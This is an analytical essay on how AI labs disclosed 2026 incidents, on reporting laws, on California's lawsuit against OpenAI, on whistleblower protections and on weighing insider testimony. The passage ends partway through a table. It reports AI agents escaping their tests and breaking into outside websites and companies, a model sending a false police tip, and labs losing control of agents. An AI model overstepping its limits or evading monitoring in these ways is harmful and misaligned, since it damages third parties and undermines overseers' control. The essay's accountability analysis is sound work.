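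In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

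Their complaint combines two delays that an investigator needs to separate, the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. If Anthropic found the tip in September and phoned the police the next day, the delay shows poor monitoring rather than a lack of candour. If it found the tip in July, it also has to explain why it didn't call sooner. Anyone who treats OpenAI's 83 days in Australia as proof of deceit should treat Anthropic's two months the same way, unless the dates of detection turn out to be very different.

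CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported in August that Meta had confirmed its incident. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported Google's incident in September. Comparing either company with OpenAI would require knowing when it detected the break-ins and when it told the victims. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI all reported such incidents months after they happened. Slow disclosure therefore seems to be common in the industry, so it is weaker evidence of anything specific to OpenAI.

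### Innocent reasons for a delay

A company may be slow to report an incident because it doesn't know about it, because it is still investigating, or because early publicity would help attackers. Each of these reasons excuses only part of the delay.

Not knowing about an incident can explain a company's delay only until the company detects it. That accounts for most of the delay over Hugging Face and up to 54 of the 83 days in Australia, but not the other 29.

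A company that is still investigating has good reason to avoid firm conclusions, but it can give notice without them. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, without knowing who was responsible. It published a fuller account on 27 July and a correction on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI had a harder job in August because it was searching billions of runs, and reporting every suspicious one would have alarmed people needlessly. Checking might reasonably take a week or two. To justify 29 days, OpenAI would have to show what it was still trying to find out about Medicare at the end of August.

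Security can justify withholding news of a flaw from the public until someone has fixed it, but never from the victim, who usually has to do the fixing. Australia could defend its two weeks of public silence on these grounds, but OpenAI can't defend its silence during the month before that.

A company may also keep quiet out of embarrassment or because its lawyers fear lawsuits. These reasons aren't innocent, but they don't require anyone to lie. Silence can still be a candour failure. Services Australia was plainly entitled to know about a break-in at its own website, so unless OpenAI can account for the 29 days of silence, they are the clearest candour failure in its 2026 record.

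Proof of deceit would need more, such as a message proposing to delay a notification until after a product launch, or a public denial by someone who knew it was false. Checking for such a denial means comparing the statement with what the company knew at the time. In an update of 28 July, for example, OpenAI said it had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI can't have been hiding the Medicare break-in if it discovered that in August, as the records suggest. If officials already knew about the wiki, the sentence was still literally true, but it would have reassured readers who didn't notice how carefully it was limited.

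Critics accuse OpenAI of admitting incidents only after others have exposed them. Koch (2026) makes this case on behalf of people who support AI whistleblowers in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, and quotes Altman's reply: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The critics are right about the wiki and about an intrusion into RubyGems, a software library, which NDTV lists among the incidents OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties had reported them. They are only partly right about Hugging Face, which announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But OpenAI notified Services Australia before anyone else had discovered the breach, and it published the six September cases itself.

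### What the law requires

The table's column for regulators is nearly empty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman on 3 August that they had "recently become aware" of it. Neither statement shows whether the attorneys general learned of the incident from OpenAI or from the news.

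California's main law on the subject is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

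- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

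No deaths or injuries, and no losses on that scale, are known to have resulted from the 2026 break-ins, so only the deception clause is open to much argument. California would have to show that OpenAI's agents deceived the company, rather than only getting past its controls, and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. KQED reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the state's AI law. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, takes a similar view of the American transparency laws passed so far.

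SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and must not mislead people about whether they follow it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Another part of the law protects certain whistleblowers.

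OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to SB 53 and the European rules, and it covers incident response, according to CIO Dive. The framework uses nearly the same threshold for severe harm as SB 53, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A lab could comply with both and never report a break-in like the one in Australia.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets shorter deadlines and covers more kinds of incident. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within:

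| Type of serious incident | Deadline after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

They must then send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

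If the code applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the code doesn't cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI sent a report, because the AI Office treats such reports as confidential. SB 53 exempts reports made to California from public records requests, and the state only has to publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

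### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

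In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety. OpenAI had repeatedly said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says OpenAI did neither adequately, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

OpenAI's technical report helps the state somewhat. It says the company's monitoring of its models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not on the kind of research where the break-in began. That would be hard to reconcile with an assurance that OpenAI constantly watched its experimental models, though a looser promise of "robust monitoring" might be defensible. The state will have to produce each statement with its date, because one that was reasonable in April may have become misleading after the signals of May and June.

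The complaint is itself imprecise in places. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's account, its own tool raised an alert on 19 July, and information from Hugging Face the next day helped connect the two investigations. The complaint also mentions break-ins at foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", but the Australian government believes the agent saw no personal data.

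According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is also not comparable with the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI says its agents broke into or damaged, since one loss of control can affect several organisations. In its July update, OpenAI had mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The dates on which OpenAI logged the losses of control would show whether the count grew because the company kept looking or whether it already knew of many more in July.

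The state says OpenAI thwarted its subpoenas by supplying some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, but refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office also said its "detailed questions" had gone unanswered. Companies often fight over how much a subpoena covers, and a refusal on stated legal grounds is not deception. It would be more serious if OpenAI had given the state an incomplete list of incidents and implied that it was complete.

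OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He described OpenAI's work since July as "extensive and transparent", pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, and said it would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. The independent reports include one by the evaluator METR.

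He is right that other labs have had such incidents, though Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). His reply answers the nuisance claim better than the charge of misleading the public, because that charge depends on what OpenAI said about its own safeguards. OpenAI has also published a lot of damaging detail about the Hugging Face incident, but it could still have withheld other incidents from the state.

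California could win its misleading-statements claim without proving that anyone at OpenAI lied, because under the unfair competition law the state only has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public. By early December no court had ruled on any of the claims. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due until mid-December at the earliest. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can demand the full list of incidents, including when OpenAI discovered each one and whom it told.

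## How insiders come forward and what deters them

Bonta's lawyers may wait months for OpenAI's full list of incidents. The employees who handled those incidents already know much of what is on it. Any of them could tell someone outside the company at any time, but most won't because they could lose their jobs and a lot of money.

### How often employees expose wrongdoing

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases that its members have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly one fraud in four.

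Nine-tenths of these cases involved people stealing from their employer or misusing its property, and employers usually want to catch people who do this. But a complaint that a lab's executives are misleading its board may go to those same executives.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is a closer comparison because it covers alleged frauds by companies. Of 216 cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

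Neither study can show how much insiders keep to themselves, since both count only frauds that somebody discovered.

### Where an employee can take a concern

Suppose a safety engineer at the invented lab knows that the model failed one of its eight tests, and learns that the directors heard about only the seven it passed.

An insider who notices an omission from a board paper would probably start with her manager. ACFE found that 32% of whistleblowers who reported to a person rather than a hotline told their direct supervisor first. If the omission was a mistake, he may be able to correct it the same day with one email to the directors. But he may have written the paper himself, or he may pass on a softened version of what she said. She should write to him, because if she raises it in the corridor and he does nothing, she will later have no proof that she raised it.

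An internal hotline lets insiders report concerns without giving their names. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for the safety staff the law covers, and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Such channels seem to help. In data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the typical fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without one, although well-run organisations are also more likely to have a hotline, which may explain some of the difference.

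An anonymous complaint at a lab may not stay anonymous. If only four people saw a failed test, anyone who reads a complaint about it can guess who wrote it. A compliance officer who answers to the chief executive is also badly placed to investigate him. In a 2024 letter to Altman, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked to whom OpenAI's reporting channels reported.

Directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so it makes sense to bring them complaints about him. That is presumably why an OpenAI employee pulled McCauley aside to mention the release in India. SB 53 makes this route less dependent on chance. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that officers and directors must receive a quarterly summary of employees' reports and the company's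 responses, except for anyone the reports implicate. However, someone at the company writes the summary, and it may arrive too late for directors to act before a launch.

Going to directors can also backfire. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2024 podcast interview that he received a formal warning after sending board members a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said the concerns he took to the board did not lead to his dismissal. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, saying they had leaked information.

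A regulator can demand documents and seek penalties, but only over rules it enforces. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of a large penalty. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager first, and is fired before she writes to the SEC, has to find protection in another law.

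A member of Congress can publicly question a company even if no law has been broken, but getting answers is harder. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's employment agreements. His staff had already asked for the documents twice in July and had not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A company can ignore such a letter for a long time, but defying a committee's subpoena is risky.

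Going to the press can bring the fastest results. OpenAI began releasing former staff from its exit terms within days of Vox's reports, after keeping those terms for about five years. But an employee who talks to a journalist has the least legal protection, and the company may be able to sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. She also loses control of how her story is presented. If she stays anonymous, readers can't judge how much she could have known.

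### The letter and the complaint of 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. They asked the labs to make four promises:

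- not to forbid or punish criticism of a company over risks from its AI
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss those risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about the risks after other channels have failed

A company could object that the last promise would let the employee alone decide when the other channels had failed, and that nobody can take back a published secret. The signatories could answer that a company with good channels would rarely face this problem. According to Axios, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but did not accept the four promises.

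No law obliged the labs to agree to the signatories' requests, but the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC a month later relied on existing rules. In a seven-page letter, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the Dodd-Frank Act and other SEC rules, according to NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations*. The Washington Post reported that the agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get OpenAI's consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential.

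SEC rules forbid impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, and the wording of a contract can be enough to break them. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, though it knew of no case in which KBR had used the statement to stop anyone. OpenAI told Grassley that it had voided its non-disparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents, but this did not address whether the old wording had been lawful.

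### Dangerous or misleading, but legal

Most whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report a breach of the law. That works for theft or false accounts, but few laws limit what a lab can build or how carefully it must test its models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as an example. If an employee had foreseen that a model might escape its test and had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because she might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was breaking.

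Whistleblower law may also fail to cover reports of deception. The engineer's directors have received a misleading half-truth. California's general whistleblower law protects reports that a company has broken a statute, rule or regulation, but an officer's duty to inform directors rests mainly on court decisions, so her report might not qualify. If the lab makes the same claim about seven tests in a prospectus for investors, it may be securities fraud, and the law protects her much better if she reports it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, even if they report it only internally. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when its shares began trading in November 2026.

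Legislators have tried to fill the gap for AI in different ways:

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Mainly staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection |
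| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
| Recipients | California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside with the power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside with the power to act | The company or a public authority |
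| Reports to the press | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in limited cases |

SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible, and according to an analysis for the California Assembly, one of the changes removed contractors. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the act, but only "covered employees", the safety staff in the table, are protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. A salesman who saw the results of the break-in test would not be a covered employee.

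The danger must also meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. Someone who had warned the state about OpenAI's agents getting into a Medicare website would have struggled to show that it did. Lawyers disagree about what an employee could win. Greenberg Traurig writes that she could claim damages for any harm she suffered, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the act lacks compensatory and punitive damages.

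The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give an employee who won her case her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She could go to court if the Department of Labor had not decided her complaint within 180 days, and no contract could make her give up these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The bill would only partly fix the problem of deception, because a false statement to directors isn't by itself a breach of federal law or a poor response to a danger. But if executives hide a dangerous test result from the people who could delay a launch, they are arguably also responding poorly to the danger, so the bill would probably cover an engineer who reported them.

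Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues write. In late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no rewards, which is a weakness if Dyck, Morse and Zingales are right that money encourages whistleblowers to come forward in health care.

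The EU's directive dates from 2019, and since August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. Under the directive, if a company punishes someone who has reported a breach, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects a person who goes to the press, if she reported the breach first and nobody acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. This protection comes close to the last promise in the Right to Warn letter. But the directive mainly helps people who work in the EU, and most frontier AI staff work in California or London. British law protects an employee who reports that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if no law has been broken, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London.

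### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Altman had said on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. Koch notes that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord with a similar commitment two days before the dismissals.

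OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders added that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (full statement in The Indian Express, 2026). They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

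Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another research organisation. He wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him orally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

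Balesni had been working on a cross-company commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. He said that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Financial Express, the three wrote that he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had support from directors and executives. Associated Press (2026) reported that he wrote on X that he thought all three had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

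Wang's case was different because OpenAI told her that she had read an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access once she no longer needed it. By her account, IT didn't, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She said that she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access, and she wrote that "none of this was hidden."

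On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being worked out while they worked on it. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. KJZZ reported that an OpenAI research leader had told staff the day before that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

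Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded quickly to the dismissals, and campaigners also voiced alarm, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). Grassley tried to speed up his bill before the news broke, so he can't have been responding to the dismissals.

### What the public evidence can settle

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, and neither Korbak nor Balesni denies having talked a lot to outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether that broke any rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers describe rules that were still being written. A dated copy of the policy would do much to settle this, and OpenAI could publish one without discussing anyone's employment.

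Other sources could confirm or contradict the individual accounts. METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it, though it declined to comment to NPR. The IT department's system should show when Wang asked the department to remove her access. Balesni's managers would know what he told them. If OpenAI's investigators found something worse than the letter describes, their report should include it.

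OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, and Wang's mistake, as she tells it, sounds like one. Outsiders can't tell whether she has left out something important or the company was much less forgiving than it says.

OpenAI has ordinary reasons for saying little. California employers usually don't have to give a reason for a dismissal, and when a company expects a lawsuit, its lawyers will tell it to keep quiet. So the lack of written reasons is only weak evidence of a pretext. Privacy is a less convincing reason, because Balesni has invited the company to write to the three of them directly, and a private letter wouldn't expose anyone.

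Anyone who thinks Korbak lost his job in retaliation for raising concerns also has to explain what changed in late September, because he had been raising them for months while OpenAI kept him in a sensitive job. The article in The Information may be part of the answer. A leak gives a company a reason to search its employees' messages, and a search can turn up breaches that it would otherwise have overlooked. That would be consistent with either an honest investigation or managers who welcomed an excuse to remove him.

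Critics see a pattern of retaliation in OpenAI's dismissals of people who had criticised it. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 looks even more like the recent cases, since he too said he had shared a document with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. But OpenAI employs thousands of people, and journalists are far more likely to report the dismissal of a safety researcher than of an accountant. Showing a pattern of retaliation would require knowing how OpenAI treated people who broke similar rules but had never criticised it. Koch, who puts the critics' case most forcefully, also helps run a group that supports AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the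 article with Sayidali, so the two articles aren't independent judgements.

All three were probably covered employees under SB 53. Korbak's conversations with METR would not count as protected reports, because METR is not on the act's list of recipients. His warnings to his superiors might count, if he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. He would then have to show a court that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. If he did, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

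The dismissal of the three employees deters their colleagues regardless of who is right, because an employee who can't tell what the three did wrong will avoid anything that resembles it, including proper conversations with evaluators. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut ties with METR. That has not happened, and OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

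### What the companies promise

A company's policy on raising concerns gives an employee a written rule to cite if her manager punishes her. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2024 that the company's policy covers reports to any national, state or local government agency. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety rules, protection from retaliation, and a process for taking such reports to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. Those codes are good for reporting bribery or harassment, but an employee worried about a model may find that the code doesn't describe the problem.

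The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compares AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, it found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so only after the reports about its exit terms. Overall, the index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

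Raters can read a policy but can't easily see whether managers follow it. All the disputed dismissals of 2026 took place at OpenAI, the company that stood out in the index for publishing its policy. That may reflect how closely journalists watch OpenAI more than it reflects the policy, but a good written policy clearly isn't enough. A company could give better evidence by publishing how many reports it received in a year, how many it found to be justified, and how many of the people who made them still worked there twelve months later. SB 53's quarterly summaries will give some of this information to directors but not to the public.

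### Whose stories come out

Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down, but he couldn't have known it would. People willing to take that risk are unusual, and tend to be alarmed, rich enough already, or both. Colleagues who saw the same events but thought them less serious would have had no reason to take it.

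The risks of speaking out also vary between employees. A foreign researcher on an American H-1B work visa usually has 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave the country, so she has more to fear than a citizen does. Former employees speak more freely than current ones, so the public often hears about how a company worked a year or more ago.

Loyalty also deters insiders from coming forward, though it is harder to see from outside. Many people join a lab because they believe it will handle a dangerous technology better than its rivals. If they see an executive mislead someone, they may stay quiet because they think a scandal would only help a worse company. Fear for the company also led Murati to back Altman's return, despite her own complaints about him.

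Silence is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose ten people at the invented lab know what the directors weren't told, and each has a one-in-ten chance of speaking publicly. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In practice they would probably watch one another, and a colleague's dismissal would make them all more cautious.

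The accounts that come out are also skewed towards criticism. Contented employees seldom write open letters, and confidentiality rules can stop them from giving the details that would rebut a former colleague's story. Subpoenas partly correct for this because they can compel testimony from people who would not have volunteered it. Murati and Sutskever gave their fullest public accounts of Altman's conduct in sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, more than a year after both had left OpenAI.

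## Weighing insiders' testimony

A witness under oath may still be repeating what somebody else told him, as Sutskever often was. His 2023 memo accusing Altman of lying helped persuade OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman. When lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo on 1 October 2025, he said that most of his supporting material had come from one colleague, Mira Murati.

### Questions to ask of any account

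Six questions help in deciding how much weight an insider's account deserves:

1. Did the witness see or hear the event, or learn of it from someone else?
2. Did anyone make a record at the time?
3. If several people say the same thing, did they find it out separately?
4. What does each of them stand to gain or lose?
5. Did the witness testify under oath and answer questions from the other side?
6. Has the accused person had a chance to answer this particular allegation?

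Suppose a tester at the invented lab tells a colleague that the chief executive hid the failed test from the directors. The colleague can truthfully testify to hearing this, but her testimony adds no support to the tester's claim. The tester has direct knowledge only that the model failed. Unless she saw the board papers or attended the meeting, she must have learned from someone else what the directors were told. Many insiders likewise have direct knowledge of only part of what they allege.

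American courts generally don't accept second-hand statements as proof that their contents are true, though there are many exceptions. They do let jurors hear them to understand why the listener acted as he did. By that standard, Sutskever's memo is good evidence that the directors had reason to worry about Altman, but much weaker evidence that he lied.

Records matter because honest witnesses misremember conversations. John Dean, President Nixon's White House lawyer, testified in 1973 that Nixon had taken part in covering up the Watergate burglary. *John Dean's Memory* (1981), by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, compares that testimony with recordings of their meetings that later became public. Dean was wrong about almost everything Nixon had said in one important meeting, and he tended to exaggerate his own role. But he was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon was involved. An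 insider at an AI lab could similarly be right about a pattern of behaviour while misremembering each conversation she cites. A mistaken detail is therefore a poor reason to reject her whole account, though her memory alone is weak evidence that a particular statement she recalls was a lie.

A witness with a grudge or a financial interest may still be telling the truth, so a motive to lie is mainly a reason to look harder for records. An account deserves extra weight if the witness lost something by giving it.

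Cross-examination helps because the opposing lawyer asks about whatever the witness left out. Most of what the public knows about the memo's sources comes from questioning by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, which had an interest in discrediting the memo.

### How the memo came about

Robertson and Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, wrote that Toner testified the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her about serious concerns. By Sutskever's own account, he discussed those concerns with the three outside directors, and one or all of them then asked him for evidence. He thought D'Angelo most likely made the request, asking something like whether he had screenshots.

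Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He confirmed in his deposition that this was his view at the time and that he had told the directors so before sending the memo. He also testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "Termination".

So the directors heard his conclusion first and then asked him to collect support for it. He had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Someone in that position tends to overlook incidents that don't fit his conclusion. He said he had been "pretty careful" and had tried to piece together many small bits of evidence. But he was making the case against Altman, and nobody wrote a defence of Altman.

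Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, a Reuters report, says Sutskever later told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, he said he had thought about Altman's removal for a year, and he described a request for screenshots. The difference could matter because notes made throughout the year would be contemporaneous records of what he saw, whereas screenshots collected in the autumn would show only what he or a colleague had chosen to keep.

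He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of disappearing email. He feared it would leak, though he called this "a generalized concern" and didn't say what harm he expected. A disappearing message is a bad way to deliver evidence, because the recipients can't reread it when somebody disputes an item. A copy survived and became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

Brockman chaired the board but did not receive the memo either. Sutskever had written a second memo criticising Brockman and could hardly have asked him to judge the first, so the omission is weak evidence of selective disclosure by Altman's accusers. When the second memo came up in the deposition, Musk's lawyers demanded a copy, and a magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to hand it over. The trial judge upheld the order and described the memo as one the board had reviewed before dismissing Altman, according to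 Swift.

Altman had no chance to answer the memo before he lost his job. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he said at the trial that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. That general denial does not make clear which items he disputes and which he would explain.

### Where Sutskever got his information

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman, and Murati's written review of Altman. Eddy then asked Sutskever where individual claims had come from and whether he had checked them.

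| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Someone who could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Kwon thought of the deployment safety board | Screenshots from Murati | Jason Kwon |
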